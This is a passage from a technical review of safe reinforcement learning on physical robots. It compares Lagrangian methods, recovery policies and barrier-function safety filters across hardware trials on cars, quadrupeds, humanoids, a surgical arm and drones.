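In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the same car but kept a multiplier in the training loop. Their method, SBSRL, requires the policy to meet the cost limit under each of several sampled models and enforces this with an augmented Lagrangian. After every episode, the program adds the new driving data to the buffer and updates the models and the policy.

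The car first collected 25,000 steps with a safe but mediocre policy. SBSRL then trained on the track in three runs of 75 episodes each, with a cost limit of 15. Vignola and colleagues report that it stayed safe throughout and improved on the starting policy's reward. They chose the limit to allow light contact with the tires, so such contact counts as safe here.

They also ran a version that applied the limit only to the average cost prediction, and it had higher costs during training. This is the most direct hardware evidence that pessimism about the model reduces violations, because both versions used the same car, task and recorded starting data. With only three runs of each, the size of the difference is uncertain. Even if all 225 SBSRL episodes had stayed within the limit, the chance of exceeding it in an episode could still be as high as 1.3% at 95% confidence, assuming equal risk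 in every episode.

The paper's safety proof does not cover the car. It applies to Gaussian processes and requires enough sampled models that at least one is close to reality. For a 95% chance of including such a model, the number needed is at least about 3·exp(nB²/2) when that number is large, where n is the number of state variables and B is a bound on how far reality may differ from the starting model. The car has seven state variables, so B = 2 gives roughly 3.6 million models, whereas the hardware trial used an ensemble of five neural networks. In the small simulated tasks that are closer to the theory, 30 sampled models were enough to avoid violations, so the formula probably greatly overestimates the number needed, but nobody can tell in advance by how much.

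Recent trials that adjust a multiplier while a physical robot learns are few, and SBSRL is the clearest example. Zhang and colleagues left tests of their ADRC rule on robots for future work. Other hardware studies protect the robot differently:

- *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adjusts the weights of the reward terms while a real four-legged robot learns. The paper notes that guaranteed near-zero violations during learning had "yet to be achieved".
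- *SLAC* (2025) first learns a set of basic movements in simulation, with penalties for collisions, excessive force and abrupt actions. The real robot then learns its task by combining these movements.
- *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) fine-tunes a robot's policy with PPO and relies on a separate recovery policy when an action looks unsafe.

### If every violation happens in a simulator

Constraint violations during training arguably don't matter if they happen in simulation and only the finished policy runs on the robot. Simulators are fast and cheap, and a simulated robot can fall 10,000 times without needing repairs, so the violations use up only computing time. The G1 and Crazyflie experiments worked this way, as does *PPO-EAL* (2026), which trains under several physical constraints in simulation and then has a real robot assemble gears without further learning.

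This reply is convincing for robots and tasks that a simulator represents well. In those cases, PPO-Lagrangian's swings above the limit matter only if they leave the final policy unsafe or waste training time.

The reply is weaker when the simulator omits something important. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, report that policies trained in simulation without constraints still cause joint collisions, excessive torque and slipping feet in the real world. They added hard and soft constraints through a conventional controller, which helped a six-legged robot cross snowy slopes and stairs. Violations can therefore move from training to deployment, where they matter more.

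Some tasks are difficult to simulate. Ha and colleagues chose the mattress and doormats partly because soft foam and small crevices are hard to model. A policy trained on flat ground could not walk on either surface. On the doormats, the robot learned to shake a leg free when it got stuck. Haarnoja and colleagues cite handling deformable objects as another case where learning on hardware may be more practical than building an accurate model.

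The usual way to prepare a policy for an unknown environment is to vary the simulator's settings, such as friction and mass, over a wide range. A policy that works across that range will probably work on the real robot too. But Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that such policies, though robust, are inefficient because they have to allow for conditions that the real robot never encounters. With further learning on the track, the race car's reward roughly doubled. Its starting policy was deliberately cautious, though, so an ordinary policy from a simulator might have had less room to improve.

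According to Josifovski and colleagues, engineers normally freeze a policy after deployment because further training is unstable and requires the robot to try potentially unsafe actions. If training does continue on the robot, constraint violations during training matter again, even if all the earlier training took place in simulation. Their method continues training on the robot under a safety constraint and penalizes changes to the network parameters that matter most for what the policy has already learned. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) summarizes their robot experiments as showing that the policy adapted with less forgetting while average costs remained under control.

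A policy that walks well can become unsafe after only a few updates. *SLowRL* (2026) started from a deliberately fragile trotting policy and counted mechanical failures, such as falls and collisions, during fine-tuning. When training could change every parameter, it caused an average of 14.25 failures over four seeds without a safety mechanism and 7.5 with one. Restricting the updates to a small set of directions in parameter space, known as low-rank adaptation, reduced the average to zero. The size and form of the updates can therefore matter as much as the quality of the starting policy.

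Starting in simulation still makes learning on a robot safer, because it can supply the cautious policy that methods like SOOPER need. How reliable that policy and the cost estimates are depends on how well they match current conditions. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends rechecking cost estimates, uncertainty bounds and routes back to safety after any change to the robot's model or surroundings, before the robot explores further. If no available trial can continue safely, physical exploration has to pause.

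## Recovery policies and safety filters added to constrained learning

The race car's program could block an action before the car carried it out and fall back on a cautious policy. A Lagrange multiplier cannot give this protection because it changes the policy between batches, which affects what the robot tends to do in the next batch. A recovery policy or safety filter acts on the next action and can be used together with a multiplier. The multiplier makes dangerous proposals rarer, and the runtime check catches some of those that remain.

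### One control step

Suppose the walking robot is 0.5 m from a wall and its policy commands a forward speed of 1 m/s. Under PPO-Lagrangian alone, the command goes straight to the motors. If the robot hits the wall, the program records a cost, but λ does not rise until the batch is complete. In a batch of ten episodes, the robot could hit the wall in all ten before the policy changes.

With a recovery policy, a critic estimates the risk that the task policy's command will lead to a collision. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, for example 0.4 against a threshold of 0.25, the program discards the command and uses an action from the recovery policy instead, such as a step backward. The program repeats the check at the next step.

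A safety filter instead looks for the smallest change that makes the command acceptable. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. Here h can be the distance to the wall. The filter requires:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach the wall at no more than 0.5 m/s from half a meter away, so the filter cuts the command from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s. At 0.3 m, the highest permitted speed is 0.3 m/s. If the robot always moves as fast as the filter allows, the remaining distance shrinks by 63% every second but never reaches zero. For a commanded velocity v and a single barrier with gradient a, the filtered command is:

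v_safe = v + a·max(0, −αh − aᵀv) / ‖a‖²

Motion parallel to the wall does not change. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula during training to avoid solving an optimization problem at every step.

### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, split the work between two policies. The task policy maximizes reward and ignores the constraint, while the recovery policy minimizes the estimated risk. The risk critic learns from:

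Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ_risk·E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 in a violating state and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the next action the robot executes, whichever policy it comes from. A violation ends the episode.

The discount γ_risk and the threshold together determine how early the recovery policy takes over. If a collision is certain in k steps, a perfect critic gives a risk of γ_riskᵏ. In the hardware trial, γ_risk was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05, so a certain collision would trigger a takeover only when it was five or fewer steps away. Raising γ_risk gives an earlier warning, but if it is too high, the critic can no longer clearly separate safe from unsafe states.

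Before the robot attempts its task, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded violations. The experimenters collected most of these by steering the robot toward the nearest obstacle.

When the recovery policy takes over, the executed action differs from the one the task policy proposed. If the task policy learned only from the executed action, it would have no data on what follows from its own proposal and might keep making the same one. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the data, storing the proposed action with the state and reward that followed. For example, if the task policy proposes moving toward a wall and the recovery policy moves the agent back, the task policy's training data records the backward movement as the result of the proposed action.

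Recovery RL was tested on six simulated tasks with 10 seeds each. In four of them, the agent had to steer around obstacles or through a maze, in one case using only camera images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbors, in one case with another arm moving in and out of the way. The score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, after adding 1 to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. On the block tasks, this required a recovery policy that planned with a learned model, and a version without a model did much worse.

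The ratio of successes to violations can obscure how many violations occurred. A run with 1,000 successes and 100 violations scores about the same as one with 100 successes and 10 violations. Looking at the separate counts reduces this concern. Recovery RL was among the safest methods on every task, and any method that had fewer violations on a task also had fewer successes on it.

The hardware trial used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. An arm had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. The trial ran an unconstrained method, a Lagrangian method and Recovery RL three times each. The Lagrangian method used the same type of critic as Recovery RL, pretrained on the same data, so the comparison mainly tests how each method used the critic. Recovery RL generally had more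 successes and fewer violations, and its ratio of successes to violations was about three times as high.

Three runs are too few to estimate how often a run goes badly. The trial is also not direct evidence of how PPO-Lagrangian would have performed, because the Lagrangian baseline updated λ from the critic's estimate instead of measured costs.

The paper's supplement reports whether the recovery policy was already active when violations occurred. In the simpler block task, it was active in 95% to 98% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation, perhaps because it was activated too late. On the surgical robot, it was active in none of the violations. The critic had not detected the danger, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

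Removing parts of the method from the simpler block task showed which ones mattered:

- Without pretraining on recorded violations, performance dropped sharply.
- Without further updates to the critic and recovery policy during the task, it dropped much less.
- Without relabeling, the task policy rarely succeeded.
- With 1,000 recorded steps in place of 20,000, the method still worked well, but with fewer than that it got much worse.

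Of the 20,000 steps, 363 were violations, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 18.

The published violation counts leave out violations in the recorded data. For the surgical robot, 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps were violations, although one collision may account for several of them. The online count therefore understates how often the arm touched an obstacle, but this doesn't make the comparison with the Lagrangian method unfair, because both used the same data. Collecting such data slowly and under supervision could reduce the harm.

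### Rejecting actions and penalizing them

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces SQRL, which combines a Lagrange multiplier with a runtime check. SQRL first trains a safety critic in a setting where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator or a slower version of the task. On the real task, the critic rejects proposed actions whose estimated failure probability is above a threshold ε, much as Bharadhwaj and colleagues' conservative critic does.

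The policy's objective also includes the term ν(ε − Q_safe), where ν is a Lagrange multiplier. This term uses an action drawn from the policy before any rejection, so it penalizes the policy for proposing a dangerous action even if the robot never carries it out.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy used on the new task keeps its discounted failure probability below ε. The proof assumes that the critic is exactly right, that its training data covers everything the robot encounters later, and that a safe action is always available. It also assumes that each action's probability of leading directly to failure is either zero or greater than ε. With ε = 0.05, the proof therefore doesn't cover tasks where a step can have a 1% chance of making the robot fall, even though 100 such steps would carry a 63% chance of a fall.

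In simulation, a Minitaur robot trained with SQRL learned to run at 0.4 m/s after pretraining at 0.3 m/s. It fell in about 5% of attempts, a third as often as with ordinary soft actor-critic. In another simulated task, a hand had to rotate a cube without dropping it. The hand dropped the cube least often with SQRL, of all the methods tested, but completed the task better with soft actor-critic. Srinivasan and colleagues left physical trials for future work.

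Thananjeyan and colleagues included SQRL in their simulated comparison, using the same critic as Recovery RL, and Recovery RL had a higher ratio on all six tasks. One likely reason is that SQRL can choose only among actions that the task policy proposes. If that policy has learned to lunge forward, every action it proposes may be a lunge, while a recovery policy can step back.

### A quadruped that learned with few falls

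The Minitaur trained with a multiplier relied on a controller to stand it up after each fall. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent falls on a 12.7 kg Unitree A1. Their recovery policy takes over when the robot crosses hand-set limits, such as a tilt of 15 degrees or a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s. The learner loses one unit of reward for every step on which the recovery policy acts, and the method uses no Lagrange multiplier.

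| Task | Training time | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 minutes | 0 |
| "Catwalk" with feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | fewer than 5 |

The policies for the first two tasks started from scratch, and nobody had to reset the robot by hand during either task. The two-leg policy had trained in simulation first. These are good results for an unstable robot, but 74 minutes without a fall is a short test. If the fall rate was constant, it could have been as high as one fall every 25 minutes, at 95% confidence.

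On the hardest task, the recovery policy controlled 82.5% of the steps at first and 67.5% by the end, so the learner was in control for roughly five to nine of the 28 minutes of balancing. On the energy task, the recovery policy's share fell from 20% to nearly zero, which is much better evidence that the learner itself had become safe.

The robot had other protection. The learner chose only settings such as step frequency and foot position, and a conventional controller turned them into motor torques. The experimenters had tuned the hand-set limits on the real A1 beforehand, using a random policy, and the table covers only the training that followed.

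Returning control to the learner too early can make the two policies alternate rapidly. In simulation, Yang and colleagues therefore returned control only if a simple model of the robot predicted that the learner would stay within the limits for a set number of steps. The table shows the effect on the catwalk task. Each row is an average over five runs of 13,600 attempts.

| Method | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward |
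|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,000 | 1,517 |
| 10 steps (0.16 seconds) | 335 | 116,000 | 1,575 |
| 20 steps (0.32 seconds) | 204 | 194,000 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 486,000 | 894 |

Looking further ahead reduced falls but took more control away from the learner. Even the safest setting had about 200 falls. On the real A1, the look-ahead required too much computation, so the recovery policy ran for one second each time it took over.

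On hardware, Recovery RL also avoided falls during the first batch of catwalk training, but its recovery policy controlled 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for the new method. Recovery RL's critic had learned from a policy trained to cause as many failures as possible, which probably made it overestimate the danger of ordinary steps. Zero falls can therefore result from the recovery policy controlling most of the steps, as well as from the learner walking safely.

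### A barrier filter on a humanoid

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) put a barrier filter between a trained policy and the motors of a Unitree H1 humanoid. The filter runs 400 times a second. Each time, it finds joint accelerations close to those the policy would produce while respecting limits on joint position, joint speed, torque and the distance between body parts. Near a speed limit, for example, it requires:

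joint acceleration ≤ α × (speed limit − current speed)

A joint that is 0.5 rad/s below its limit may then accelerate at no more than 5 rad/s² if α is 10 per second.

The policy had already been trained with a safe reinforcement learning method that uses no Lagrange multiplier and ends episodes at random when the robot breaks a constraint. The table gives violations per second on the real robot for two versions of the filter. One keeps the torques as close as possible to the policy's, and the other does the same for the accelerations.

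| Limit | Policy alone | Filter matching torques | Filter matching accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better version reduced violations by 92%, almost entirely by enforcing the torque limits. It reduced joint-speed violations by only a quarter, and the other version increased them. The policy's training had covered torque but not joint speed. Because the policy was no longer learning, these results apply to deployment and do not show how many violations the filter would prevent during training.

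Neither version had any violations in simulation. Muraccioli and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to errors in the robot's model and a delay in estimating outside forces, especially when a foot hits the ground. The H1's actual mass differed from its official model by more than 8 kg, and they could correct this only roughly. They show that if such errors change the joint accelerations by at most δ, a joint can exceed its speed limit by up to δ/α. With δ = 5 rad/s² and α = 10 per second, that is 0.5 rad/s.

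Respecting joint limits also doesn't keep a robot upright. On simulated uneven ground, the H1 lasted a median of 10 to 11 seconds with or without the filter. Without the filter, 79% of trials ended because a joint exceeded a limit. Adding it made that far less common, but more trials ended in falls. The filter may spare the joints, but a fall can do more damage than a joint moving slightly past its limit.

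### Training behind a filter

If a safety filter runs during training, the policy learns from the outcomes of altered actions. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that an on-policy algorithm must store the action its policy proposed, as Recovery RL does, along with the outcome of the filtered action. This is because the old policy may never have chosen the filtered action, which would make PPO's probability ratio meaningless for that action. An off-policy algorithm can store either action.

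Their filter checks each proposed action by searching for a sequence of safe motor commands that ends in a state from which the robot can remain safe. They trained PPO to fly a simulated Crazyflie drone in a figure eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. With the filter, safe starting states and a penalty on the filter's corrections, 0.22% of training steps violated a constraint. Without any of these, 82.8% did, and a direct penalty on violations reduced this only to 67.0%. The remaining violations with the filter occurred because they had softened the constraints so that it could always find a solution.

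Filtering also sped up learning, because the drone spent no time exploring states it would have to avoid later. Policies trained without the filter did worse when tested with it, and in one case the return fell from 222 to 200.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the safety filter from policies trained with it. With a correction penalty of 1, the return fell from 214 to 31. With a penalty of 10, it stayed at 211, but the drone still violated constraints. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that good performance alone does not justify removing a filter, because the safety guarantee applies to the filtered actions and not to the policy itself.

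Yang and colleagues measured the same dependence in a navigation task for *CBF-RL*. They tested each policy in 1,000 random environments and defined success as reaching the goal without a collision.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

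The policy trained only with a filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained with no protection. The safety reward, which penalizes proposed actions that the filter would change, accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the last column. Adding the filter to this reward raised success from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the filter prevented violations during training, which the reward alone did not.

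A policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid was then trained in simulation with the combined method. On the real robot, the policy avoided obstacles and climbed stairs up to 0.3 m high without a safety filter. This shows that a policy can learn to act safely on its own, but the paper does not report a violation rate for the hardware.

A perfect safety filter blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable failure and changes no others. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training behind such a filter causes no violations, and that the best filtered policy achieves as much reward as the best safe policy. The proof also requires that the robot starts in a safe state, its dynamics stay the same, and the filter remains in place after training.

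In simulated tests, a car had to reach a goal or drive around a circle. One filter predicted the result of taking the proposed action and then braking, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. It had no violations in five runs per task. A second filter, which used a learned estimate of safety, had some violations but fewer than CPO. Stopping is a safe fallback for a car, but may not be for a walking robot, which could fall over if it stops midstride.

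### When the multiplier receives too little cost

Adding a filter to PPO-Lagrangian can cause a problem because the filter lowers the measured cost, and with it λ, without making the policy's proposed actions any safer. According to Zhang and colleagues, a falling λ is usually meant to allow more exploration when cost is well below the limit. With a filter, cost may be low only because the filter is intervening often.

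Suppose the walking robot's policy would average 45 unsafe steps per episode without the filter, but the filter reduces this to 2. With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01, λ falls by 0.23 per batch and drops from 1 to zero in five batches. Training then no longer penalizes the policy for actions that the filter will correct. If the filter later fails, because a camera is blocked, for example, the robot may exceed the limit immediately, and λ must increase again from zero.

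One remedy is to base the penalty on proposed actions, as SQRL does, though λ then depends on the critic's accuracy. Another is to treat each correction as a cost with its own limit. This keeps λ above zero while the policy relies on the filter, but an overcautious filter can push λ far too high. In the A1 comparison, the recovery policy intervened on 75.6% of steps. At that rate, a filter would intervene 756 times in 1,000 steps. If the limit were 25, λ would rise by about 7.3 per batch, and the policy might learn to stand still.

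These calculations follow from the update rule, but the hardware studies in this section did not test them. The A1 method and the filter methods for the Crazyflie and G1 all use a fixed penalty on interventions. A fixed penalty cannot decay to zero, but someone has to choose its size.

### What a filter needs

A filter has to predict what an action will do, so it needs a model or a learned substitute for one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that the quality of these predictions matters greatly even in simulation. When they added noise and varied the simulated drone's dynamics to train policies for a real Crazyflie drone, the filter allowed violations on 2.7% to 11.9% of training steps, up from 0.22%. They designed the filter for prediction errors of up to 0.052, although the largest they measured was 0.127, because the largest errors were outliers. The real drone flew only the finished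 policies.

Learned filters also have the problems of cost critics. *ProSh* bounds expected cost throughout training, but the bound depends on the accuracy of its backup critic. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes how filters that work from camera images learn from the cautious behavior of a safety policy but then have to evaluate the actions of a policy that takes more risks. Their estimates can therefore be poor in the states where the robot needs them.

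Safety filters are also limited by what the robot can sense. A barrier filter that relies on the distance to a wall cannot stop the robot from walking into a glass door that its camera doesn't detect. Noise can also make a safe state look unsafe, or an unsafe state look safe. Yang and colleagues cite uncertain state estimates as a reason for training a G1 policy that doesn't need a filter at runtime.

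Finally, a safety filter needs at least one safe action to choose from. In the barrier calculation for the wall, the walking robot could slow down immediately. If it can brake at no more than 2 m/s², it needs 0.25 m to stop from 1 m/s, and a sensing delay of 0.1 seconds adds another 0.1 m. The total is 0.35 m, so a filter that first reacts 0.3 m from the wall is too late, even with a perfect model. The filter has to account for braking distance and intervene earlier, which leaves the learner less room to explore.

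Several constraints can also conflict. On simulated uneven ground, the H1 filter found no action that satisfied all of its limits about 5% of the time with the torque version and 11% with the acceleration version. Muraccioli and colleagues tried two fallbacks: damping the joints until a solution reappeared, and temporarily returning control to the policy with only its torques limited. Neither clearly helped the robot stay up longer, and the formal guarantee does not apply while a fallback is running. *FAITH* (2026) trains a network to produce a filtered action even when no action passes its safety test. This action balances the predicted danger against the distance from the original command, and it may still be unsafe.
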